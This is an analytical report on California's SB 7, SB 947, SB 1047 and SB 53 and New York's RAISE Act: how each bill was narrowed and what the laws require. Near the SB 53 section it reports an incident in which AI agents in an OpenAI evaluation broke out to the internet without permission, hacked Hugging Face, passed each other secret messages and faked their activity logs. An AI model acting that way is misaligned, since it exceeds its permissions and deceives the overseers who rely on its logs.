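The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation, whereas SB 7 would have set a flat penalty of $500. Enforcement capacity may matter more than the amount. The Labor Commissioner's office had estimated that enforcing SB 7 would cost at least $603,000 in the first year. California has nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, but the office said it would need more money if it received more than a few dozen complaints.

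Business groups remained opposed. After the veto, CalChamber (2025) had offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". By June 2026, it and its allies complained that SB 947 undid concessions made in SB 7 and still covered low-risk uses. The first complaint was fair at the time, because the bill had restored the ban on predictions. The final amendments removed that ban, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes CalChamber in September still objecting to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The law kept SB 7's definition of an ADS, which includes any covered software that merely assists a decision. But the objection to undefined standards is stronger, because most of the law's duties now depend on the words "solely" and "primarily", which it does not define.

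### One sector or one organised constituency

A bill limited to the workplace can still fail. California's AB 2930 stalled even after the Senate narrowed it to employment, and Newsom vetoed SB 7, which had covered only employment from the start. Workplace bills also face many of the same opponents as broader bills, because hospitals, counties and retailers are all employers. All three groups opposed SB 947.

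SB 7's smaller scope reduces the cost to government. The Assembly Appropriations Committee gave an example in which ten state agencies each hired two people, for a total of $3 million a year. Public bodies' estimates for AB 1018, which covered many sectors, were far higher.

Union backing was not enough to make a bill law either. The same federation sponsored SB 7 and SB 947, and a large union co-sponsored AB 1018, which failed. Since SB 7 and SB 947 had the same author, sponsor and sector, SB 947's narrower duties are the best explanation for why Newsom signed it but vetoed SB 7. They cannot be the whole explanation, because he had asked for a trial of the privacy agency's rules and signed SB 947 without one.

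The politics had also changed. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed the bill on his last day to act on legislation before leaving office. It also reports that he had not ruled out running for president and said California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". In the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, says workers had "demanded" that the state lead on regulating AI at work. Newsom signed four bills she had singled out that day. Her statement is evidence that unions pressed for the laws, but it appeared in the governor's press release and does not show that their pressure changed his mind.

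The unions clearly provided persistence. McNerney introduced SB 947 less than four months after the veto, with the federation again as sponsor, and the legislature passed it by the end of August. The concessions also partly followed union membership. Current employees kept most of their protections against automated dismissal, while job applicants and independent contractors, whom unions are less likely to represent, lost theirs. But the federation also lost the ban on behavioural predictions, which it had wanted for its own members.

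Local Law 144 has survived, but it depends on complaints, and hardly anyone makes them. The job applicants it protects are not organised. They rarely know one another, often cannot tell whether software rejected them, and have no union to complain on their behalf.

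## From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier models and then signed a narrower one before he did the same with the No Robo Bosses Act. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills.

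### The first definition of a covered model

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". In the version of 20 March 2024, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had already used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting to the federal government.

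The performance test would have broadened the bill over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would eventually have been covered.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the developer found the model safe, it had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place before training, including a way to shut the model down completely.

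In June 2024 Wiener dropped the performance test and added a cost condition, so a covered model now had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill would now cover less over time instead of more. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of compute then halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applies. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost between $70 million and $110 million, depending on the chips.

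Mowshowitz expected the new condition to have little practical effect at first, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. The condition mainly reassured universities and start-ups that the bill did not apply to them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it to give that reassurance, stressing that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

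Developers who adapt other companies' models had a separate worry. By July the definition also included any covered model that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

### The August amendments and the duties that remained

Wiener amended the bill again in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main concessions were:

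- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, took over its most important tasks, including updating the compute threshold. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would oversee that work.
- Developers no longer certified anything under penalty of perjury. They sent statements of compliance to the attorney general instead.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
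- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance".
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model had no duties as a developer.

The limit on penalties was probably the largest of these concessions. A developer that skipped its safety tests would have owed no penalty unless the violation led to harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, but Calvin notes that the legal standard for granting one is high.

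Other August changes made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the state. The state had to issue binding rules for auditors, who faced penalties if they knowingly made false statements.

The bill that reached Newsom still imposed substantial duties. Before training a model, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to fully shut the model down. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not copies of an open model that others had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results and take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An independent auditor would check the developer's compliance.

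The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that just met the cost threshold, that meant about $10 million and then $30 million.

### The veto and the expert report

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI was heading and could keep pace with it.

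Governor Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need to act without Congress. He did not criticise SB 1047's audits or its shutdown requirement.

The first two objections are hard to satisfy together, because covering smaller models would broaden the bill and sparing the harmless uses of large models would narrow it. Wiener had added the $100 million condition as a concession to protect smaller developers, and the governor then criticised the bill for focusing on the most expensive models.

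After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out in June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It favoured publishing information about risks and safety practices, reporting harmful incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

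Beyond disclosure, the report called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone could not fully understand a new technology's harms. It argued that outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have fewer commercial ties to the developer.

The report recommended that thresholds use training compute, if at all, only as an easily applied first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. It warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer could build a risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while a revenue test might cover a large firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. It also recommended that the state be able to change what the thresholds measure, as well as their numerical values.

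### SB 53 expands in July 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that added public safety protocols and incident reports. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the amendments as following the experts' recommendations.

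A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed more amendments, which Wiener had agreed to. These added yearly independent audits starting in 2030. The committee compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It acknowledged complaints that few qualified AI auditors existed, but thought a deadline more than four years away would help create a market for them.

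The expert report favoured outside assessment of the risks that models pose, but the audits in the July text were narrower. The text required an auditor to check whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and to identify any part too vague to check, so a developer could have passed by following a weak but clear protocol.

The July amendments also added a revenue test to SB 53, which until then had defined a large developer by compute alone. The committee quoted the expert report's doubts about compute and, in response, required that a large developer also have more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules. The test was meant to spare start-ups, but revenue measures company size, which the same report had advised against using.

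### The September concessions

Legislators amended the bill again on 5 September, in the last days of the session, "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The amendment raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. New York later adopted this figure along with the 10^26 compute threshold. The committee does not explain the choice of $500 million.

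| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Models covered | A large developer's general-purpose models, unless its protocol excluded them as harmless | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
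| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to property | If it causes death or injury |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Developer must report it | No report required |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
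| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $10 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Cure period | 30 days for a first minor violation | None |

Even in July, the attorney general had limited power over definitions. The office could update the definition of a large developer, but could not extend it to less wealthy developers or those behind the frontier without new legislation. It could have replaced compute with a better measure, while the Department of Technology can only recommend that change.

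Some of the September changes made the bill stricter. Under the July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, however much compute it used. The final text puts basic duties on every developer that passes 10^26 operations. It lowers the top penalty but also removes the protection for minor mistakes. Under the July version, the penalty for an unknowing violation that put nobody at risk was at most $10,000, and the developer could avoid it by fixing the violation. The final text sets a single limit of $1 million and requires the amount to depend on the violation's severity.

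### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025. Lawfare describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems. The law centers on catastrophic risk and uses the same threshold as Connecticut's SB 5, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

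A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks, secures its models against theft and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The law does not set a required level of safety for models, but the developer has to follow its own framework.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Neither has to hire an outside evaluator. The final list of what a framework must cover omits the July requirement to disclose whether a developer could shut its models down.

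Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if it leads to death or injury;
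- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. The September amendments removed contractors, so this protection does not cover outside testers or auditors.

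Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. As the committee describes it, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would apparently face no fine under the act.

These duties are cheap for the state to administer. In its floor analysis, the California Legislature (2025) put the cost to the Office of Emergency Services in the low millions of dollars a year.

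### Did SB 53 answer the veto?

SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised, dropped the training-cost condition, and added a condition based on the developer's revenue. The table applies four versions of the definition to hypothetical models.

| Model | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million to train, developer with $5 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
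| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million to train, developer with $200 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Basic duties |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, $30 million to train, same developer as the first model | Covered if it performs as well as a 10^26 model | Not covered | Covered unless the developer excludes it as harmless | Not covered |
| Specialised biology model, 10^24 operations, start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

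The biology model is the kind of case Newsom described, and no version would have covered it. The second model shows one way SB 53 is broader than SB 1047. SB 53 has no $100 million cost condition, so falling compute prices no longer take a model out of the law. However, a developer with modest revenue has only the basic duties.

SB 53 did more to meet his other objections. Because its duties concern only catastrophic risk, it does not impose strict standards on ordinary uses. Its incident reports and risk summaries should produce some of the evidence he wanted, and the yearly review gives the legislature a chance to update the definitions. The review is weaker than the mechanism in SB 1047, which would have let a state agency adjust the compute threshold itself.

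A crude threshold is also easier to defend in a lighter law. Wrongly covering a harmless model could have meant an audit and a delayed release under SB 1047, whereas under SB 53 it means some extra documents. This makes covering too many models less burdensome, but it does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold. SB 53 therefore addressed the complaint about burdens much better than the complaint about size.

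In a September 2025 letter, CalChamber and two technology trade groups argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size" and quoted the expert report's warning about company-level tests. Broader coverage probably would not have won their support, since they also asked for lower penalties, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents and a 60-day cure period.

### Workable or hollow

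Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. It also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, and that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it a "victory for reasonable voices".

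Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, saw SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. Newsom also used the word "blueprint" when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Elsewhere he was less enthusiastic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The advocacy group mainly objects that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their commitments. Enforcement has to start with press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions.

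The September amendments weakened the second of these sources. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. For example, the act might not cover the job of an engineer who works on a model's speed and finds evidence of a dangerous flaw. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of law, but a dangerous model does not necessarily violate any law. An earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), attributed the weaker final text to lobbying by the technology industry.

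Both views of the law can be right about different companies. Anthropic's argument fits a developer that already publishes detailed commitments, because SB 53 penalizes breaking them. But a developer that wants to avoid liability can write a vague framework that is hard to violate. The audits proposed in July would have exposed that tactic, because auditors would have had to report unclear passages. Under the final law, the attorney general has to argue in court that a framework is too vague to comply.

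### The law in operation since January 2026

The law took effect in January 2026. A month later, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law and that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The federal government was hostile even to this lighter law. The New Republic reports that a draft order by President Trump, which would have cut funding to states with such laws, called SB 53 "burdensome".

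SB 53 faced its first major test that summer. Between June and July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation exploited a software flaw to access the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing a report by the research group METR, says the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

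Under the final definitions, that position is understandable. Nobody died or was injured, so a loss of control did not count. Nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The faked logs look like deception of the developer, but the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July 2025 text of SB 53 would probably have required a report of the attack. Under that text, loss of control had to be reported if it damaged property, including intangible property such as data. Deception outside a test designed to provoke it had to be reported even if it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed that wording. OpenAI published its own account of the attack, but SB 53 would not require another developer to do the same.

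Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because its penalties extended to property damage and theft, but the attorney general would still have had to show that OpenAI had violated one of the bill's requirements. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

There is little public information about compliance with SB 53. State lawmakers told Mission Local it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a survey of the state's AI safety laws dated 17 November, mentions no fine under SB 53 and no amendment to it. The first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints and the first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The incident report will give only anonymous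 totals, so it may show how often developers reported problems but not which developers did.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists basic questions that remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. The guide supports the law as a first step but says that California needs better outside assessment and fuller information about serious incidents.

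Newsom has moved in that direction. Moses reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November but were not yet public the next day. He also ordered agencies to speed up new state laws on AI auditors, including SB 813, though these laws do not require any developer to hire one. Outside checks and shutdown were central to the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

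In early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. SB 1047 could have kept a particular model off the market, but it was not designed to slow the whole field.

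## New York's RAISE Act, before and after signature

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shrank much as California's frontier bills did, but it kept one name throughout and the process took about a year. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, introduced it in March 2025. Their bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required developers to hire outside auditors every year. Legislators dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill on 12 June. They later dropped the ban in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the chapter amendment that replaced it, S 8828, on 27 March 2026.

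The text Hochul signed in December was the one the legislature had passed in June, so the two share a column here.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with full duties | Over $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model | Same, but a distilled model counts only if its compute cost exceeds $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
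| Ban on deployment with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Fees on developers | None | None | Yes |

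### What the legislature gave up before the vote

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, required auditors to check a developer's compliance with all of the bill's main section. That section required "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, so an auditor would have had to judge the safeguards as well as the paperwork. The developer would then have had to publish the audit report, with redactions.

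The whistleblower section protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks if they reported a substantial risk of critical harm, whether or not the developer was breaking any law. A person who suffered retaliation could receive up to $10,000.

The first amended version, Senate bill S 6953-A, kept both provisions but changed the fines from a share of compute cost to fixed amounts. The maximum fines are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million on training frontier models, and lower under the amended version for one that has spent more. For a first violation, a developer that had spent $2 billion would have faced a fine of up to $100 million under the March bill and up to $10 million under the amended one, and now faces up to $1 million.

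A second round of amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports concerns about what audits would cost developers and whether they would work. California's expert group, however, endorsed independent risk assessment in its final report, published within days of the vote. Bores's office believed that state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

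The legislature also made a smaller change to how the bill treated distillation, a technique for training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The March bill counted every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, while the June text excluded the cheapest ones. The June text also dropped a requirement that companies write a safety protocol before starting their first very large training run.

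### How the deployment ban disappeared

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

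The ban covered models that were too risky even if the developer had judged them safe. MultiState described it more narrowly, as applying to models that the developer itself determined were too risky. The attorney general could have sued a company that misjudged the risk and asked a court to stop the deployment. "Deploy" also included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company that kept a dangerous model private but ran it as an agent on its own systems could therefore have broken the law.

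In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The complaint fits the ban well, though the passage does not single it out. The bill did not specify how likely a catastrophe had to be before the risk became unreasonable, and developers have no agreed way to measure that likelihood. The legislature could have defined unreasonable risk or told an agency to do so, but the chapter amendment instead deleted the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards, and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction under the act.

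The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it considers risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and must publish a summary of the results when it releases one. It could apparently find a serious risk, publish the summary and still release the model legally, unless doing so violated its own framework. The legislature's findings still mention developers "taking due care", but none of the operative sections requires it.

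The ban may have been in effect for about a week. The December text was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Eight days later, she signed the amendment postponing the act to 1 January 2027. By then both houses had voted to repeal the ban, so the attorney general had little reason to enforce it.

### Audits and compute cost in the amended law

The RAISE Act's June text neither required yearly audits nor protected whistleblowers. The legislature had already removed both provisions, so their removal was not a condition of Hochul's signature. Two published accounts differ from that text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by a corporate law firm, says that the law Hochul signed in December contained both provisions and that the amendment removed them. Crouse's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*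 (2025) also lists audits in the bill that passed.

The amended law does not require any developer to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Its provisions on third parties only require disclosure. A large developer's framework must describe in detail how it handles the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can apparently say so. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay calling for mandatory assessments, likewise concludes that the law leaves third-party assessment almost entirely to developers.

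Voluntary promises do become binding, however. If a developer commits in its framework to having outsiders test every new model and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a fine. As with SB 53, this gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

The amended RAISE Act still uses the amount of training compute to decide which companies it covers, but no longer the cost of that compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* can blur this distinction when it says the amendment replaced a "compute-based definition" of a large developer with one based on revenue, although it correctly keeps 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model. The act covers only companies that train a model above that level, counting any later fine-tuning, and their revenue determines whether they have the full duties or only the basic ones.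 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only build products on other developers' models are not covered.

A start-up with $40 million in revenue that spent $400 million of its investors' money on a frontier model would have been subject to every duty in the June text. Under the amended law, it would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would face no fine under the act for ignoring these duties, because the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

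The change has the opposite effect on a company with $5 billion in revenue that spends $60 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The June text would not have covered the model, but the amended law imposes full duties on the company. This case will become more common as compute gets cheaper. For now, the bill's supporters worry more about companies with high training costs and low revenue. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that many AI developers raise large sums while earning little, and that the cost test would also have reached Chinese companies with relatively low revenue.

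### The 72-hour deadline and the new office

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. For imminent dangers, both states require a report within 24 hours.

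The amended law kept the June text's reporting deadline but replaced its list of incidents with California's definitions. The June text required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls or certain unrequested behaviour if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the June text would probably have required a report, and the amended law would not. Berman and Oberfield count the restriction to more egregious events among the industry's successes. OpenAI's hacking incident of summer 2026, which California officials considered below their reporting threshold, would probably fall below New York's too.

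The amendment broadened the act in one respect, its definition of catastrophe. The threshold fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the definition now expressly includes a model evading its developer's or user's control. But catastrophic risk now triggers only duties to assess, disclose and report.

The main addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement amounts to registration rather than licensing, because the act doesn't let the office reject a developer for having a dangerous model.

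Large developers also fund the office, with DFS setting each one's share of the cost of administering the act. New York City's hiring law shows why dedicated funding matters. When state auditors found enforcement of that law ineffective, the agency responsible blamed limited resources. With the fees, the DFS office does not have to compete for general tax revenue, but it may still struggle to recruit people who understand frontier models.

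The office can also make rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies this as a major difference from California, where an agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's office may require further reports or publications, such as information about what a developer did after an incident. It could probably demand more detail about outside evaluations, but it is much less clear that it could require the evaluations themselves. The statute fixes the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

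The state spent the autumn of 2026 preparing for the law to take effect. In September, Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

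### Bargaining after the vote

New York's governor has 10 days to act on a bill after receiving it, or 30 when the legislature is out of session. MultiState explains that lawmakers customarily wait to send a bill until the governor asks for it. Hochul received the RAISE Act in December, almost six months after the vote. The threat of a veto was credible because she had used the same custom in 2023 on a ban on non-compete agreements, which the legislature passed in June and she vetoed on 22 December.

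Without a deal, the sponsors would therefore have had to start again in January and win both houses a second time, a delay that would have been worse for them than for Hochul. She could veto the bill, which might anger its supporters but would leave companies free of new duties.

She opened with a proposal that was almost word for word California's SB 53. City & State reports that she treated it as her best offer and that the talks seemed to reach a stalemate. Legislative leaders then won back the 72-hour deadline and the stronger office. They also won two wording changes, so that frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, rather than how it approaches them, as in the California text. The changes may matter in court because a developer can be fined for violating its framework, and a detailed framework is easier to violate.

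The sponsors lost the ban, the cost test and nine tenths of the maximum fines from the bill that passed. But they did better than Hochul's first offer, gaining several provisions and losing nothing that is publicly known. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, while Berman and Oberfield thought it went no further in substance than California's. New York's law is stricter on deadlines, repeat violations and registration, but unlike California's, it has no section protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers.

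Most of this bargaining left no official record. New York's governor and legislative leaders settled the terms in private, and the public learned of them from the approval message and the press. In California, by contrast, when legislators weakened SB 53 in September 2025, a committee analysis listed the changes as responses to opponents' concerns. New York's S 8828 did pass both houses between its introduction on 8 January and its signing on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026), a bill-tracking service, but members were voting on terms their leaders had already agreed to.

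Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven bills that reach her, by MultiState's count. A sponsor who expects such a negotiation has a reason to keep some demanding provisions in the bill to trade away. The RAISE Act's sponsors gave up the audits in June, before the governor had formally asked for anything, and had to make more concessions in December. No one can know whether keeping the audits until then would have saved the ban.

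The device does shorten the process. In California, a veto and a narrower second bill took Senator Wiener a year. Hochul got a comparable reduction about three months after signing, without a veto, and the sponsors never risked having no law in the meantime.

### Why California's text suited both sides

In December 2025, large developers were about to come under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's requirements are now mostly the same, so a company can largely reuse its California documents. Cooley advises that one compliance programme can cover both states, apart from differences such as the reporting deadline and the disclosure of owners.

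This alignment mattered a good deal to companies that had complained for years about a patchwork of state laws. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed it as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The amended law also lets DFS accept reports made under equivalent federal rules, if any are adopted, so developers would not have to meet two separate reporting standards.

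Hochul could sign a prominent AI safety law without making New York much stricter than California, where most of the industry is based. A copy of a law that another Democratic governor had just signed was also easier to defend as moderate. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her as having long balanced measures backed by groups such as unions against those backed by business. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws only eight days before she signed the act, and nearly identical rules in two large states were harder to attack as inconsistent. That last motive is an inference, but she did present the law as a response to federal inaction and as a "national standard".

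Lobbying probably also influenced the result. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed her changes after technology companies lobbied. Gounardes's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), describes millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology firms. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the bill, blamed super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, and credited parents with helping to get the bill signed. The last two accounts come from the winning side, which had an interest in making the opposition look formidable.

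Bores had argued for the bill in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He wrote that companies under competitive pressure skip safety steps because their rivals do, and that minimum standards had already dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. This argument supports a minimum standard that every serious competitor must meet. The amended law sets a minimum for disclosure but lets each developer choose its own level of safety.

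### A bill to bring back outside checks

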